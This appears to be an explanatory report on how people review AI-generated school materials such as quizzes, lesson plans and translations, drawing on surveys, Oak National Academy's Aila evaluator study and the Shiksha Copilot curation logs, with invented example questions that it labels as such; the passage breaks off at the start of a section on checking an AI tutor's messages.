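# Human review of AI-generated educational content for children, and its limits when reviewers lack subject knowledge

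## What is being reviewed, and who reviews it?

Schools, publishers and tutoring companies use generative AI, software that writes text or draws pictures on request, to draft material for children. They usually want an adult to look at the draft before a child does. This is generally called human-in-the-loop review, meaning that a person must examine the AI's output, and can change or reject it, before anyone uses it. The term covers anything from a science editor reworking an exercise line by line to a teacher glancing at a worksheet before photocopying it.

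Some kinds of AI-generated educational material are much easier to check than others. Teachers have to read a lesson plan to teach from it, so they have a fair chance of noticing a bad step before class. A quiz item reaches the child more or less as written, along with an answer key that determines which answers are marked correct. Reading passages and stories have no answer key. Illustrations and videos contain factual details that few people think to check, such as the number of legs on an insect or the clothes on a villager. A translation needs a reviewer who reads both languages. A live AI tutor's messages appear during a conversation with a child, so a reviewer has only seconds to check them.

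Teachers make most of these materials themselves. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) reports results from Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys teachers in England with three questions a day. In late 2025, among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% used it to plan lessons, 50% to write quizzes and 45% to write test materials. In primary schools, 55% made images with it. Teachers also described using it to adapt texts for different reading ages and to write Social Stories, short narratives that prepare a child for an unfamiliar situation. In Dallas, a teacher at a dual-language school told Fortune (2025) that she uses ChatGPT to translate everything into Spanish.

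### How many teachers do this

About six in ten teachers in US public K-12 schools (kindergarten through high school) used AI for their work in the 2024-25 school year, according to a Gallup survey of 2,232 teachers reported in Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*. That work includes letters and paperwork. Smaller shares used AI at least monthly for tasks closer to the subject of this report: 37% to prepare to teach, 33% to make worksheets or activities, and 28% to modify materials for particular students.

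*Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports a newer Gallup survey, in which 59% of K-12 educators used AI in the following school year. The one-point drop means very little because the two surveys drew on different panels. Gallup questioned 1,952 educators from its own panel, according to *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026). The earlier sample came from a teacher panel belonging to RAND, a research institute.

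Whether teachers' use of AI still appears to be growing depends on who is surveyed and what they are asked. EdWeek's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 62% of 590 teachers used AI tools in their classrooms in autumn 2026, compared with 61% a year earlier and 34% in 2023. The same article cites a RAND survey in which use of AI for maths teaching rose from 45% to 74% between 2025 and 2026. The teachers who were going to try AI may have already done so, and may now be using it for more things.

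When Teacher Tapp asked teachers about the last lesson they had planned, only 14% had used AI for it, and 1% had used it for the whole plan. The OECD found that about one in three teachers across its education systems had used AI at work, but the share was about 75% in Singapore and under 20% in France and Japan. Euronews (2025) reported that 64% of EU teachers who use AI have it generate lesson plans or activities.

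### One question, from prompt to child

Suppose someone at an American publisher asks an AI model for ten multiple-choice questions about the seasons, for ten-year-olds. One of them reads: "Why is it warmer in July than in January?" The choices are:

- (a) The Earth is closer to the Sun in July.
- (b) The Earth's axis is tilted, and in July our half leans towards the Sun.
- (c) The Sun burns hotter in July.
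- (d) There are fewer birds in July.

The answer key gives (a), which is wrong because the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. The right answer is (b). This example is invented, and a current model would rarely get this fact wrong, but many adults believe (a), so it is a fair test of a reviewer.

The publisher's editor is the first person who might catch a mistake. Khan Academy, a large provider of free online courses, says on an undated help page that its staff use language models to brainstorm sample questions, generate diagrams and proofread, and that all the resulting content is "carefully reviewed, edited, and approved by our content team before publication". By its own account, the team verifies factual accuracy, many of its content specialists hold advanced degrees in their fields, and outside subject experts help to develop and review content. The page gives no figures for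 how many drafts the team rejects, how long an editor spends on an item, or how many mistakes turn up later. The process it describes also applies to published articles, exercises and videos; an editor can't review a message that an AI tutor writes on the spot before the student sees it.

A school district or platform may then pay a curator to pick suitable items from a large pool. Our question looks good to the curator because it is short and on topic, and an editor has already approved it.

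Then the classroom teacher, who knows the children but has the least time, decides whether to assign it. In NPR's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), a biology teacher in California said AI had cut the time she needed to write multiple-choice questions from over an hour to five minutes. A maths teacher near Chicago said she had given up on AI questions because finding the mistakes took so long that she might as well have written the questions herself. Both can be right, because the time saved depends on how much checking the material needs and how much the teacher does. Wespieser found that 35% of teachers in England who don't use AI believe it won't save time because the output needs checking.

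If the quiz is part of a tutoring service, a supervising tutor may also review it. The AI drafts each reply to the child, and the tutor approves it before the child sees it. If the answer key is wrong, the AI may draft a reply explaining to a girl who correctly chose (b) why she is mistaken, and the tutor has a few seconds to notice the error.

The last adult is a parent, who may see the marked quiz that evening. This hardly counts as review under the definition above, because the child has already used the material, but the parent can still correct any errors for that one child.

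Few questions go through all five people. Wespieser says most teachers who use AI rely on general-purpose chatbots rather than specialist education products, and a teacher who types a request into ChatGPT is editor, curator and teacher at once. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that in a Gallup survey of 2,069 US teachers in early 2026, 18% had received any formal guidance on using AI and 34% had received no guidance, formal or informal. Teachers without guidance have to decide for themselves what to check and how thoroughly.

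Some school systems are restricting children's direct use of AI, which puts more responsibility on adults. Utecht reports that New York City has paused student-facing AI tools up to 8th grade for the 2026-27 school year, affecting about 600,000 students, but has not placed a similar restriction on teachers. Those children can still get AI-written worksheets from their teachers.

### What a reviewer may know or not know

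The seasons question has more wrong with it than the key, and different people would notice different faults.

Subject knowledge means knowing a discipline well enough to recognise a plausible falsehood. A reviewer needs some astronomy to see that (a) is false. Without it, they can reread the question and find nothing wrong, because (a) is fluent and fits the everyday experience of feeling warmer near a fire. Primary teachers are at risk of missing such errors because they plan lessons across many subjects and nobody is a specialist in all of them.

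Teaching knowledge means knowing how children of a given age learn and misunderstand a topic. An astronomer would correct the answer key and might leave (d) alone. A good teacher would remove (d), because no child believes birds are involved, and would keep (a) as a wrong answer, because a child who picks it reveals a misunderstanding.

Some evidence comes from Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that supplies lesson materials to teachers in England and runs an AI lesson planner. In *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues describe how 20 qualified teachers on Oak's staff, with an average of 14 years' experience, judged 311 AI-written quiz questions in their own subjects. The weak questions tended to contain clues to the right answer. For example, all the wrong answers were negative traits when the right one was positive,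 or only the right answer repeated words from the question. A child could score well on such a quiz without knowing the material. In the good questions, the wrong answers drew on common misconceptions. Because the reviewers were experienced Oak employees judging Oak's own product, the study is a better guide to what experienced teachers look for than to what an average teacher would notice when busy.

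Teaching knowledge also helps reviewers judge whether content suits a child. RAND's *Supporting Responsible AI Use in Schools* reports that pre-kindergarten teachers use generative AI less than teachers of later grades do, and that they have concerns about whether it is developmentally appropriate for young children.

The third kind is cultural and linguistic. A cultural insider is a reviewer who knows the culture or language portrayed from living in it. Somebody from Santiago or Sydney would notice a problem in the first line of our question, because July is a winter month in the southern hemisphere. A Spanish version could be in flawless Spanish and still make no sense to a child in Chile. No single reviewer can know all the cultures and languages in a large school system. *Relief or displacement?* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 teachers in a US district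 whose students speak more than 160 languages between them.

A reviewer may have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An astronomer may not know how ten-year-olds think about the Sun, and an excellent primary teacher may believe (a). Knowing that a qualified person checked the content is therefore of little use without knowing what that person was qualified in.

### Substantive review and checkbox review

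In a substantive review, the reviewer compares the content with a standard and can say what was checked and how. This reference standard must come from outside the AI model, such as a textbook, a syllabus, or an answer key from a source the reviewer trusts. A checkbox review records approval without evidence that anyone compared the content with any standard.

In an example of the first kind, a reviewer checks a question about the seasons against the class's science textbook. The reviewer finds in the chapter on the Earth's orbit that the planet is farthest from the Sun in July, changes the key from (a) to (b), and adds a note: "Key corrected against textbook, Earth and Sun chapter. Question true for northern hemisphere only. Option (d) too silly, replace." A colleague can repeat or dispute that check.

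In the second kind of review, the reviewer reads the question, sees that the English is clean and the topic is on the syllabus, ticks a box labelled "accurate and age-appropriate", and signs. The signed question still has the wrong answer key when it goes out.

A substantive review leaves something to inspect afterwards, while a ticked box leaves only a name and a date. This difference has little to do with the reviewer's character. Someone who ticks the box may have thought hard about the question and may be right, and someone who does a substantive review may consult a bad textbook. Khan Academy's process can't be classified from outside, because its help page lists the right sort of checks but doesn't show what an editor compared a given exercise with. Time pressure and volume can also turn substantive review into box-ticking without anyone deciding to allow it.

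### Why mistakes matter more when the reader is a child

Adults often have some chance of catching errors in AI-written text, because they know a little about the subject or have other sources to hand. A child studying the seasons for the first time has neither, and has also learned to trust what comes from school.

In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) tested how far this trust goes. An adult misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was hidden. She told some children the wrong place and marked it with an arrow for others. At first, all of them searched where she had indicated. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other spot, but those who were told kept being fooled, even though each search showed them that she had been wrong.

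Children can be selective about whom they trust, though. In *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004), three- and four-year-olds listened to two people name familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. Children who could reliably tell which speaker had been wrong then preferred to learn new words from the other. They could do this because they already knew what the objects were called. Children can't check new lesson material in the same way because they don't yet know the answers. Both experiments used preschoolers and live speakers, so they support the general worry about trust but don't directly test how a ten-year-old responds to a worksheet.

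An early mistake can also last. A child who has learned that summer comes from being near the Sun has an explanation that feels complete, and may see no reason to swap it for a harder one about the angle of sunlight. This makes later lessons harder to follow, because a child who thinks distance causes summer may struggle to see why Australia has winter at the same time. Clark and colleagues warn that inaccuracies in AI-made content can worsen misconceptions in classrooms, but they take this point from earlier work and did not measure it. It is hard to say how long an error from one quiz item stays with a child.

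A teacher who writes a faulty question misleads one class of perhaps 25 children, but a faulty published question reaches 10,000 if 400 teachers assign it to classes of that size. The editor's few minutes of review therefore matter far more than any later reviewer's, and later reviewers have reason to assume that somebody has already checked the question. A publisher that learns of the error can correct it for everyone. But when a chatbot makes the same mistake for many teachers who send it similar requests, there is no shared question to withdraw, and each teacher has to find the error alone.

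## How is an expert review designed?

Before a substantive review of an AI's draft begins, someone has to decide how much material a reviewer looks at at a time, what standard it has to meet, who is qualified to judge each part, and what happens when two reviewers disagree. Oak National Academy has published its criteria, the instructions it gives its AI models and a comparison with teachers' ratings, so outsiders can see how it made several of these decisions for its AI lesson planner, Aila.

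### What Aila draws on

Oak had a large collection of teaching materials before it launched Aila in September 2024. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) reports about 13,000 open resources, including slide decks, worksheets, quizzes and videos. Specialist teachers designed and checked them for every National Curriculum subject. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, published a month later, reports about 10,000 lessons, so the total seems to depend on what Oak counts.

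A teacher first enters a subject, an age group or a lesson title. Aila searches Oak's lessons for similar ones, using lists of numbers that represent what each lesson is about. A second model ranks the matches, and the teacher can pick one as the basis for the new lesson. Aila then sends that lesson and the teacher's request to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 2024). Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Oak uses the term "content anchoring" for telling the model to stay within the chosen lesson.

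Clark and colleagues cite government research in which retrieval from a good collection raised accuracy from 67% to 92%, though those figures aren't for Aila. The benefit also depends on Oak having a suitable lesson and on the teacher choosing it, which is optional. Oak National Academy quotes a secondary teacher who trusts Aila because it draws on Oak's materials. That is a good reason to trust a lesson on a topic Oak has covered, but a weaker one for other topics.

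### What to review, and against which criteria

A reviewer can assess a whole lesson or one block of it, such as a single quiz question. Small blocks get closer attention, and the editor can see from a verdict on one question exactly what to fix. But some faults only appear when you compare blocks, for example when a final quiz tests something the lesson never taught. Oak therefore specifies which parts of the lesson plan each of its criteria applies to. It checks the wrong answers in quizzes using the quizzes alone, compares the final quiz with the lesson's key learning points, and looks for cultural bias across the whole lesson.

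The verdict can depend on whether a whole lesson or a single section is reviewed. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate AI model that screens each section of an Aila lesson for unsafe content while the lesson is being created. When Oak ran the same model on finished lessons, its verdicts often differed from the original ones. For example, the model might block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" because of its title, but might approve it when given the complete lesson, a suitable religious studies class for 15- and 16-year-olds about the ethics of such weapons. Oak had to rerun its tests section by section to match what teachers experienced.

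The next step is to set criteria clear enough that two people would apply them alike. Oak first wrote a rubric for its human authors, based on research into teaching and memory, with principles such as explaining things in small steps. All of Oak's expert teacher-authors used this rubric to review lessons. Oak later drew on the same principles to write 24 quality and accuracy benchmarks for Aila's lessons. Five are true-or-false checks, such as whether a quiz repeats a question, on which two careful people should nearly always agree. The other 19 use a scale from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for judgement.

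One of the 19 criteria, whether the answers to a quiz question are "minimally different" from one another, shows how hard it is to write a good one. Oak wanted wrong answers that would tempt a child who hadn't understood the lesson, so a 5 meant subtle differences and a 1 meant obvious ones. But Oak's original instructions to its AI evaluator also assigned a 1 to options that were "too obvious or too similar", so a question could get the lowest score because its wrong answers were silly or because they were nearly correct. The instructions also called for a right answer "only slightly more accurate" than the wrong ones, which comes close to requesting two right answers. Two separate criteria would be easier to apply: whether a well-informed child could defend any answer other than the one marked correct, and whether each wrong answer reflects a mistake that children really make.

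### Matching reviewers to criteria

Each criterion should go to a reviewer with relevant knowledge of the subject, children of the intended age or the culture portrayed. One person may have all three kinds of knowledge, but the organisation has to confirm this before relying on a single reviewer.

In its quiz study, Oak made the mistake of not separating primary from secondary expertise when it gave questions to its 20 teachers. Clark and colleagues found one teacher's scores unreliable for this reason and discarded them, leaving 19 raters. Oak also told the teachers to skip any question they were unsure about, which is a sensible rule and easy to apply. Without it, a reviewer who doesn't know the answer has to guess, and the guess looks just like an expert's judgement in the records.

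In everyday use, the teacher who requests an Aila lesson is its last reviewer. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a randomised trial with 464 teachers in 108 schools. Teachers who were encouraged to use Aila saved around 49 minutes a week on average, and new teachers and those less confident in their subject knowledge were more likely to see their workload fall. The people who gain most from the tool may therefore be among the least able to check what it produces. Urquhart (2026), Oak's interim head of AI quality and safety, writes in *Choosing AI for your school?* that non-specialists and early-career teachers may not notice errors.

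### How closely Oak's evaluator matched teachers

Teachers can't rate thousands of lessons every time Oak changes Aila, so Oak built an automatic evaluator, a language model that scores lessons against the 24 benchmarks and gives a reason for each score. Clark and colleagues ran it on 4,985 lessons in five subjects. Users created 2,249 of these, and Aila produced the rest without teacher input or anchoring. The evaluator consistently gave below-average scores for the wrong answers in quizzes, so Oak used the "minimally different" criterion to test whether the evaluator's scores agreed with teachers' scores.

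Each teacher rated about 16 questions from 1 to 5 and explained each score as if giving feedback to a trainee. Oak compared the 311 ratings with the evaluator's average score over ten runs and found that the evaluator was much harsher. It then rewrote the evaluator's instructions using the teachers' explanations. The new version covered whether wrong answers were plausible, belonged to the same category as the right one, and had a similar grammatical form. It also included real questions with teachers' scores and comments as examples.

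The table shows how the match changed. Some of its percentages combine categories that Clark and colleagues report separately.

| Evaluator compared with teacher | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 19% | 27% |
| Same score or one point apart | 50% | 61% |
| Three or four points apart | 24% | 16% |
| Evaluator's score lower | 75% | 62% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |

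Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of ratings after allowing for chance. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the scores were paired at random. It weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.32 between the evaluator and the teachers means their weighted disagreement was 68% of what random pairing would produce. Researchers commonly label values in this range "fair".

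This is a real improvement, but I wouldn't be the only reader to find it a weak basis for approving individual questions.

Even after the revision, the evaluator's score differed from the teacher's by at least two points on 39% of questions. The evaluator gave a 1, the worst score, to 78% of the questions that teachers had scored 1, but teachers agreed with only 22% of the 1s it gave. Oak prefers an evaluator that is too strict to one that is too lenient, which makes sense if a person then checks whatever it flags.

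Only one teacher rated each question, so it is hard to say how much better the evaluator could have done. If two teachers would often disagree, 0.32 may be close to the best possible result. Well-trained raters can agree much more closely on some tasks. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), two people with experience of tutoring maths practised together on a detailed rubric, then separately rated AI-written lessons for training tutors. Their kappa was 0.72, although the rubric and material were different from Oak's. Oak also appears to have tested the new instructions on the same 311 questions it took their examples from, so the improvement might be smaller on other questions.

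Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a question is sound. One question in Oak's study was about the type of government France had immediately after the Revolution. The answer marked correct was "a constitutional monarchy", and one of the wrong answers was "a democratic republic". The teacher gave the question a 4, and the evaluator's average rose from 1.5 to 3.7 after the revision, so the two now agreed. But France became a republic in 1792, and a child who takes "after the Revolution" to mean after the fall of the king could reasonably choose that answer. Neither the teacher's comment nor the evaluator's mentions this. Both were judging how well the wrong answers were written and had not been asked whether one of them might be right.

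### Recording judgements and settling disagreements

When a review has more than one reader, each should record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. A reviewer who already knows that a colleague approved a question, or that an AI evaluator gave it full marks, has less reason to check it carefully, so a second approval adds little evidence. The tutors who reached a kappa of 0.72 trained together but rated separately. This is a good arrangement because discussion helps people understand the criteria without influencing their ratings.

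The reviewer should also write down a source for every factual claim so that a colleague can repeat the check. For important facts, a separate textbook is a better source than the Oak lesson on which an Aila lesson is based. The Oak lesson is convenient, but checking against it would miss any error the AI copied from it.

If two reviewers disagree about a fact, they should go back to the source. If the source doesn't settle it, a third person can decide. Averaging their scores doesn't resolve the disagreement. If one reviewer spots a wrong answer key and gives a 1, and another misses it and gives a 5, the average of 3 doesn't correct the key. If the reviewers agree about the facts but understood the criterion differently, someone needs to rewrite the criterion. Oak did something like this when it studied the questions on which its evaluator and its teachers differed most.

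If content is edited after approval, the changed part and anything that depends on it need another review. For example, Aila has a "make this harder" option, and a harder question may need a different answer key. Translation changes every sentence, so the translated version needs its own review. A change log makes this manageable by recording what changed, who changed it and why, and which version is approved. Oak analyses the changes teachers make inside Aila, but teachers can also download the files and edit them outside the system.

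Some errors will get past reviewers, so users need a way to report them. Aila has a feedback button and an email address, and Oak's support team sorts the messages and passes problems to its developers. Learners can also flag possible errors. In *StudentBench* (2026), adults preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, could dispute answers written by AI tutors. The tutors whose practice problems experts preferred tended to receive fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the test sections combined. A dispute doesn't confirm an error, so someone still has to check it. Ten-year-olds may also be much less willing than adults to dispute a computer's answer.

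### How test publishers check their questions

People who write school tests dealt with these problems long before generative AI. Their professional rulebook in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three research and professional associations publish jointly. NCME's *Testing Standards* says the associations have done this since 1966 and made the 2014 edition free to read in 2021. The standards cover trials as well as expert review. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), which covers the 1999 edition, says that the people who try out new questions should be as representative as possible of those who will take the test.

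England's national tests for primary schools show how an expert review can be designed. The Standards and Testing Agency's *Test development handbook* describes the process, and a separate government body, Ofqual, regulates the agency's work. Every question goes through an expert review and a technical pre-test, a large trial that shows how the question performs with pupils. Many also go through an earlier review or trial. According to the agency, its researchers and statisticians study the results of each trial and can recommend changes, but nobody may change a question after the technical pre-test. The trial results would no longer apply to a reworded question. Once the agency has assembled the test, experts review it as a whole, and the agency may replace any question they object to.

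Fairness review is a separate job from checking the content. ACARA's *Test development* explains that First Nations educators review the material for Australia's national tests for inclusivity and cultural safety. Pupils from every state and territory then try the questions. ACARA adds that the experts who analyse the results are independent of the agencies that write the questions.

A trial can reveal faults that are hard to see on the page. ACER, an Australian test publisher, tried a map-reading question with Year 1 pupils and found that low performers were disproportionately likely to get it right and high performers to get it wrong. ACER suspected that many children were guessing, perhaps because the map was upside down or they had trouble remembering left and right, and deleted the question.

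AI content pipelines usually leave out the trial with pupils. Oak's quiz study compared an AI model with teachers, and no children answered the questions. *ConnectED* (2026), which describes a Vietnamese lesson planner, reports results on 3,119 exam questions, preparation times, and surveys of 18 teachers and 214 students, but no controlled study of whether students learned more. Surveys can show whether students liked a lesson, but they're a poor way to find a faulty answer key. A separate fairness review is also easy to leave out. Oak has benchmarks for cultural and gender bias, but having a language model score a lesson for bias is very different from having a panel of people who know the culture review it.

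These omissions have a practical reason. A national test takes a long time to develop and gives every child the same questions, whereas a teacher may want an AI worksheet for tomorrow morning. It would make little sense to run a trial for one class's worksheet. A trial makes much more sense for a company that gives the same AI-written question to thousands of children, especially since its platform may already be collecting their answers.

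### A quiz question with two defensible answers

Suppose a publisher uses AI to write a maths quiz for ten-year-olds, and one question reads: "A shape has four equal sides. What is it?"

- (a) A square
- (b) A rhombus
- (c) A rectangle
- (d) A trapezium

The answer key gives (a). This example is invented, like the numbers below.

The editor sends two reviewers the question, its answer key and the lesson's page on shapes, because what counts as a good answer depends partly on what the class has learned. A maths specialist decides whether a child could defend any answer other than the key. A Year 5 teacher decides whether the question suits the age group and whether the wrong answers reflect real mistakes. Both can comment on anything else they notice, and neither sees the other's verdict.

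The teacher approves the question because the wording is simple and most of her pupils would say "square". The specialist rejects it because a shape with four equal sides is always a rhombus, but is only a square if it also has right angles. He records the page of the class textbook that defines a rhombus. The teacher hasn't recorded a source for the key because it seemed obvious. They look at the textbook together, and she agrees that (b) is at least as good an answer as (a). She also points out that many children don't realise a square is a kind of rhombus, so the option is worth keeping.

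The editor changes the question to "A shape has four equal sides and four right angles. What is it?" On the second reading, the specialist notices that this version has three defensible answers, because a square is also a rectangle and a rhombus. The specialist suggests "Which shape must have four equal sides and four right angles?" Now only (a) is right, because a rhombus doesn't need right angles and a rectangle doesn't need equal sides. The editor logs both changes and the reasons for them.

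A fairness reviewer then checks whether the wording would disadvantage some children for reasons unrelated to geometry. American children call a trapezium a trapezoid, for example, so the US edition needs a different word in (d).

The publisher then tries the question with pupils. This trial would probably have exposed the original fault if both reviewers had missed it. Suppose 300 children answered the first version as part of a longer test. Of the 100 who did best on the rest of the test, 40 chose "square", compared with 70 of the 100 who did worst. The usual check is to subtract the second proportion from the first, which gives 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. The result should be positive, and a negative one means that stronger pupils are losing marks, often because they have seen something the author missed. The publisher would also want a few children to explain their answers to the corrected version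 aloud, in case they read "must have" as "has".

The English version passes review, and the publisher has it translated into Spanish in a hurry. The translator writes "puede tener" ("can have") instead of "must have". A rhombus and a rectangle can both have four equal sides and four right angles, so the question again has more than one correct answer. Some weeks later, a teacher reports that the quiz marked a girl wrong for choosing "rombo" (rhombus) and that she had a good argument for it. The publisher checks the log, finds that nobody reviewed the Spanish wording, corrects it, and asks every school that used that version to re-mark the question.

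## What do expert reviewers change?

Comparing each AI draft with the version the reviewer approved can show what a review achieves, and researchers have done this for two deployments in schools. In India, reviewers corrected lesson plans before teachers received them, and in the UK, tutors corrected an AI tutor's messages while a student waited for the reply. The reviewers in both cases knew the subject, so their edits give some idea of what a well-qualified person notices and bothers to fix.

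### Lesson plans in Karnataka

*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson planner that 1,043 government school teachers in the Indian state of Karnataka used between December 2024 and March 2025. The planner covers science, maths, social science and English for grades 5 to 10, in English and in Kannada, the state's main language. Karnataka's education department requires lesson plans in a five-stage format (engage, explore, explain, elaborate, evaluate). Before they had the tool, teachers typically spent 45 to 90 minutes preparing a plan for the official record.

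A plan goes through several checks before it reaches a teacher:

1. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, drafts the learning objectives for a topic.
2. A reviewer, whom the project calls a curator, corrects the objectives and adds any that are missing.
3. The model writes a lesson plan from the corrected objectives and from passages of the state textbook.
4. A curator reads the plan one block at a time, rates each block and revises it if necessary. A block might be an explanation, an activity or some quiz questions.
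5. A second model translates the finished plan into Kannada, and a Kannada-medium curator reviews the translation.

The project had 23 curators, a mix of experienced teachers and student teachers. All had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject they reviewed.

In English, the learning objectives needed the most work. For a grade 10 lesson on the reflection of light, the model drafted three: understand reflection, explain its laws, and describe how light behaves on polished surfaces such as mirrors. The curators expanded the list to seven, adding the image in a plane mirror, the difference between concave and convex mirrors, the images each kind forms, and what people use them for. Nothing in the model's list was false, so a reviewer looking for mistakes could have approved it. The curators had to know the topic to see that half of it was missing.

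Curators then changed very little of the lessons written from these objectives. They rated 96.13% of 7,744 English blocks suitable for the classroom, 3.53% as needing minor adjustment, and 0.34% unusable, typically because the text was incomplete or contained an error message. They edited 314 blocks, or 4.1%. About 70% of the edits affected only formatting, such as line breaks, bold type and punctuation. The remaining 29% changed the content of roughly 92 blocks, or 1.2% of the total.

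Curators often edited the content of multiple-choice questions because the answer choices were wrong. Maths curators said most of their edits were to assessment questions, where they found incorrect options or the same answer listed twice. Curators said they took extra care with these questions because students use them directly. They also marked the correct answers to help the teacher.

The 4.1% edit rate does not include the earlier work on the objectives, which made the lessons better. Curators said that strong objectives often led to plans that needed little editing. A publisher that skipped the work on objectives and reviewed only the finished lessons might well get worse drafts, and could not count on the same low edit rate.

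### What a low edit rate can mean

Dennison and colleagues take the low edit rate as a sign that the AI's English content was generally reliable, which may be right, but lenient reviewers would also produce a low rate. Curators would edit 4% of blocks if 4% contained an error and they found them all, or if 8% contained an error and they found half. Nobody can calculate recall, the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds, from a log of edits. Measuring it takes a separate test, such as planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

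There is some evidence that leniency played a part. Individual curators edited between 0% and 16.67% of their blocks. Edit rates also varied by subject, from 0.82% in social science to 6.16% in English, but the variance between curators was nearly four times the variance between subjects. At least one curator gave every block the same rating, while others used several categories. In interviews, some curators described themselves as more rigorous than their colleagues.

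The curator who edited nothing wasn't necessarily careless. Curators worked on different plans, so some may have had better drafts, and a curator who reviewed only a few blocks could have a very high or very low edit rate by chance. In a statistical test, the differences between curators were larger than chance would explain, but the effect was small. Edits in English were largely a matter of taste, so a curator with strong views on style could also have a high edit rate without correcting any errors. Telling these explanations apart would have required two curators to review the same plans independently, but each Shiksha Copilot plan had only one.

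The lesson on reflection gives a rare chance to check a finished plan, because Dennison and colleagues print it in full as a sample. They don't comment on its accuracy, but anyone who compares it with a physics textbook will find at least three mistakes:

- One quiz question asks which of four options is not a use of convex mirrors. Two of the options are telescopes that gather more light and shaving mirrors that enlarge the face. Both of these need concave mirrors, so the question has two right answers.
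- The plan gives shaving mirrors as an example of concave mirrors forming magnified real images. A real image would be upside down. A person shaving stands close enough to the mirror to see an upright, virtual image, as another question in the same quiz implies.
- The plan says the angles of incidence and reflection lie in the same plane as the reflecting surface. In fact, the two rays lie in a plane at right angles to the surface of a flat mirror.

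This plan shows that a faulty multiple-choice question could pass through the whole process, even though curators said they checked multiple-choice questions most carefully. One plan out of 991 is too few to estimate how common such mistakes are. The question about convex mirrors has the same fault as the shape question in the invented maths quiz.

One curator, who had worked on 42 plans in English and social science, thought that "an expert teacher is definitely required" for learning outcomes, but that an ordinary teacher could spot the two or three small things that needed changing in a lesson. It makes sense that learning outcomes require more expertise, since the reviewer has to notice what is missing. But social science had the lowest edit rate of any subject, and the English edits were mostly about style, so this curator may have seen few of the errors that troubled the maths curators.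 The comment also covers only the faults the curator noticed. An ordinary teacher who hasn't studied physics would have little reason to question the sample plan's claim about shaving mirrors.

### The Kannada translations

Kannada curators edited 94.4% of the blocks in 26 translated lesson plans, including 99.0% in maths, 97.2% in science and 88.9% in social science. Only 2.5% of the edited blocks changed in formatting alone. Nearly all the edits concerned language, and the structure of the lessons was largely sound.

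The translation model often translated English sentences word for word. Long sentences became ungrammatical, and others were grammatical but confusing or unnatural. Many individual words were wrong. Curators replaced a word meaning "glasses" with the word for mirrors, and "uniformity" with the mathematical term for symmetry. They changed "freedom fight" to "freedom struggle", the phrase Kannada textbooks use for India's independence movement. Some terms were half English, such as "oxygen cakra" for the oxygen cycle. A fluent speaker who had never taught science could have fixed the grammar, but might not have known which term the children's textbook uses.

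The Kannada team changed almost everything it saw, so it is unlikely that curators in general were approving content without reading it. But the Kannada curators were checking grammar, terminology and consistent style, and a native speaker notices an unnatural sentence on first reading. Because a false statement about mirrors can be perfectly fluent, their edits give no reason to think they would have caught a physics error that survived the English review.

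Correcting nearly every block takes time, which may be one reason the logs contain only 26 finished Kannada plans, compared with 965 in English. All the teachers taught in Kannada, and they used the English plans when there was no Kannada version. They then had to find the Kannada wording themselves, and nobody reviewed it.

### What teachers did with the finished plans

Teachers could freely edit their own copies of the curated plans. They created 5,542 copies and changed 85 of them, or 1.53%. For the Kannada plans, the figure was 1.28%.

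Teachers were not satisfied with every plan they left unedited. They edited about 2% of plans, but marked about 13% as needing some improvement and another 2% as not meeting requirements. Many also needed the plans as paperwork, and about 61% of users did all their planning on a single day. Teachers who write plans to satisfy an inspector have little reason to correct anything the inspector is unlikely to object to.

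In interviews, teachers said they adapted the lessons in their heads, adding activities and examples from training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. One English teacher with 18 years' experience said teachers submit a one-page plan for a lesson that takes 10 to 15 class periods, and teach far more than they write down. These unwritten changes probably account for many of the missing edits. But the researchers relied on interviews, surveys and logs, so nobody knows how often teachers corrected errors before class without recording the changes. Newer teachers tended to follow the written plans more closely, so the curator may have been the last person to question the content of their lessons.

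Teachers also noticed problems that curators were unlikely to see. A grade 6 maths teacher said that even material labelled for beginners required number skills her students were still learning. Others wanted diagrams in lessons on parallelograms and photosynthesis, or said that examples from distant parts of Karnataka meant little to their students. A curator with a maths degree can confirm that an exercise is correct, but doesn't know whether a particular class can do it.

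### Checking an AI tutor's messages

Unlike the curators, who could take their time over a block, the tutors in the UK deployment worked during live conversations. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. Google and Eedi, an online maths platform, ran the trial in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15.

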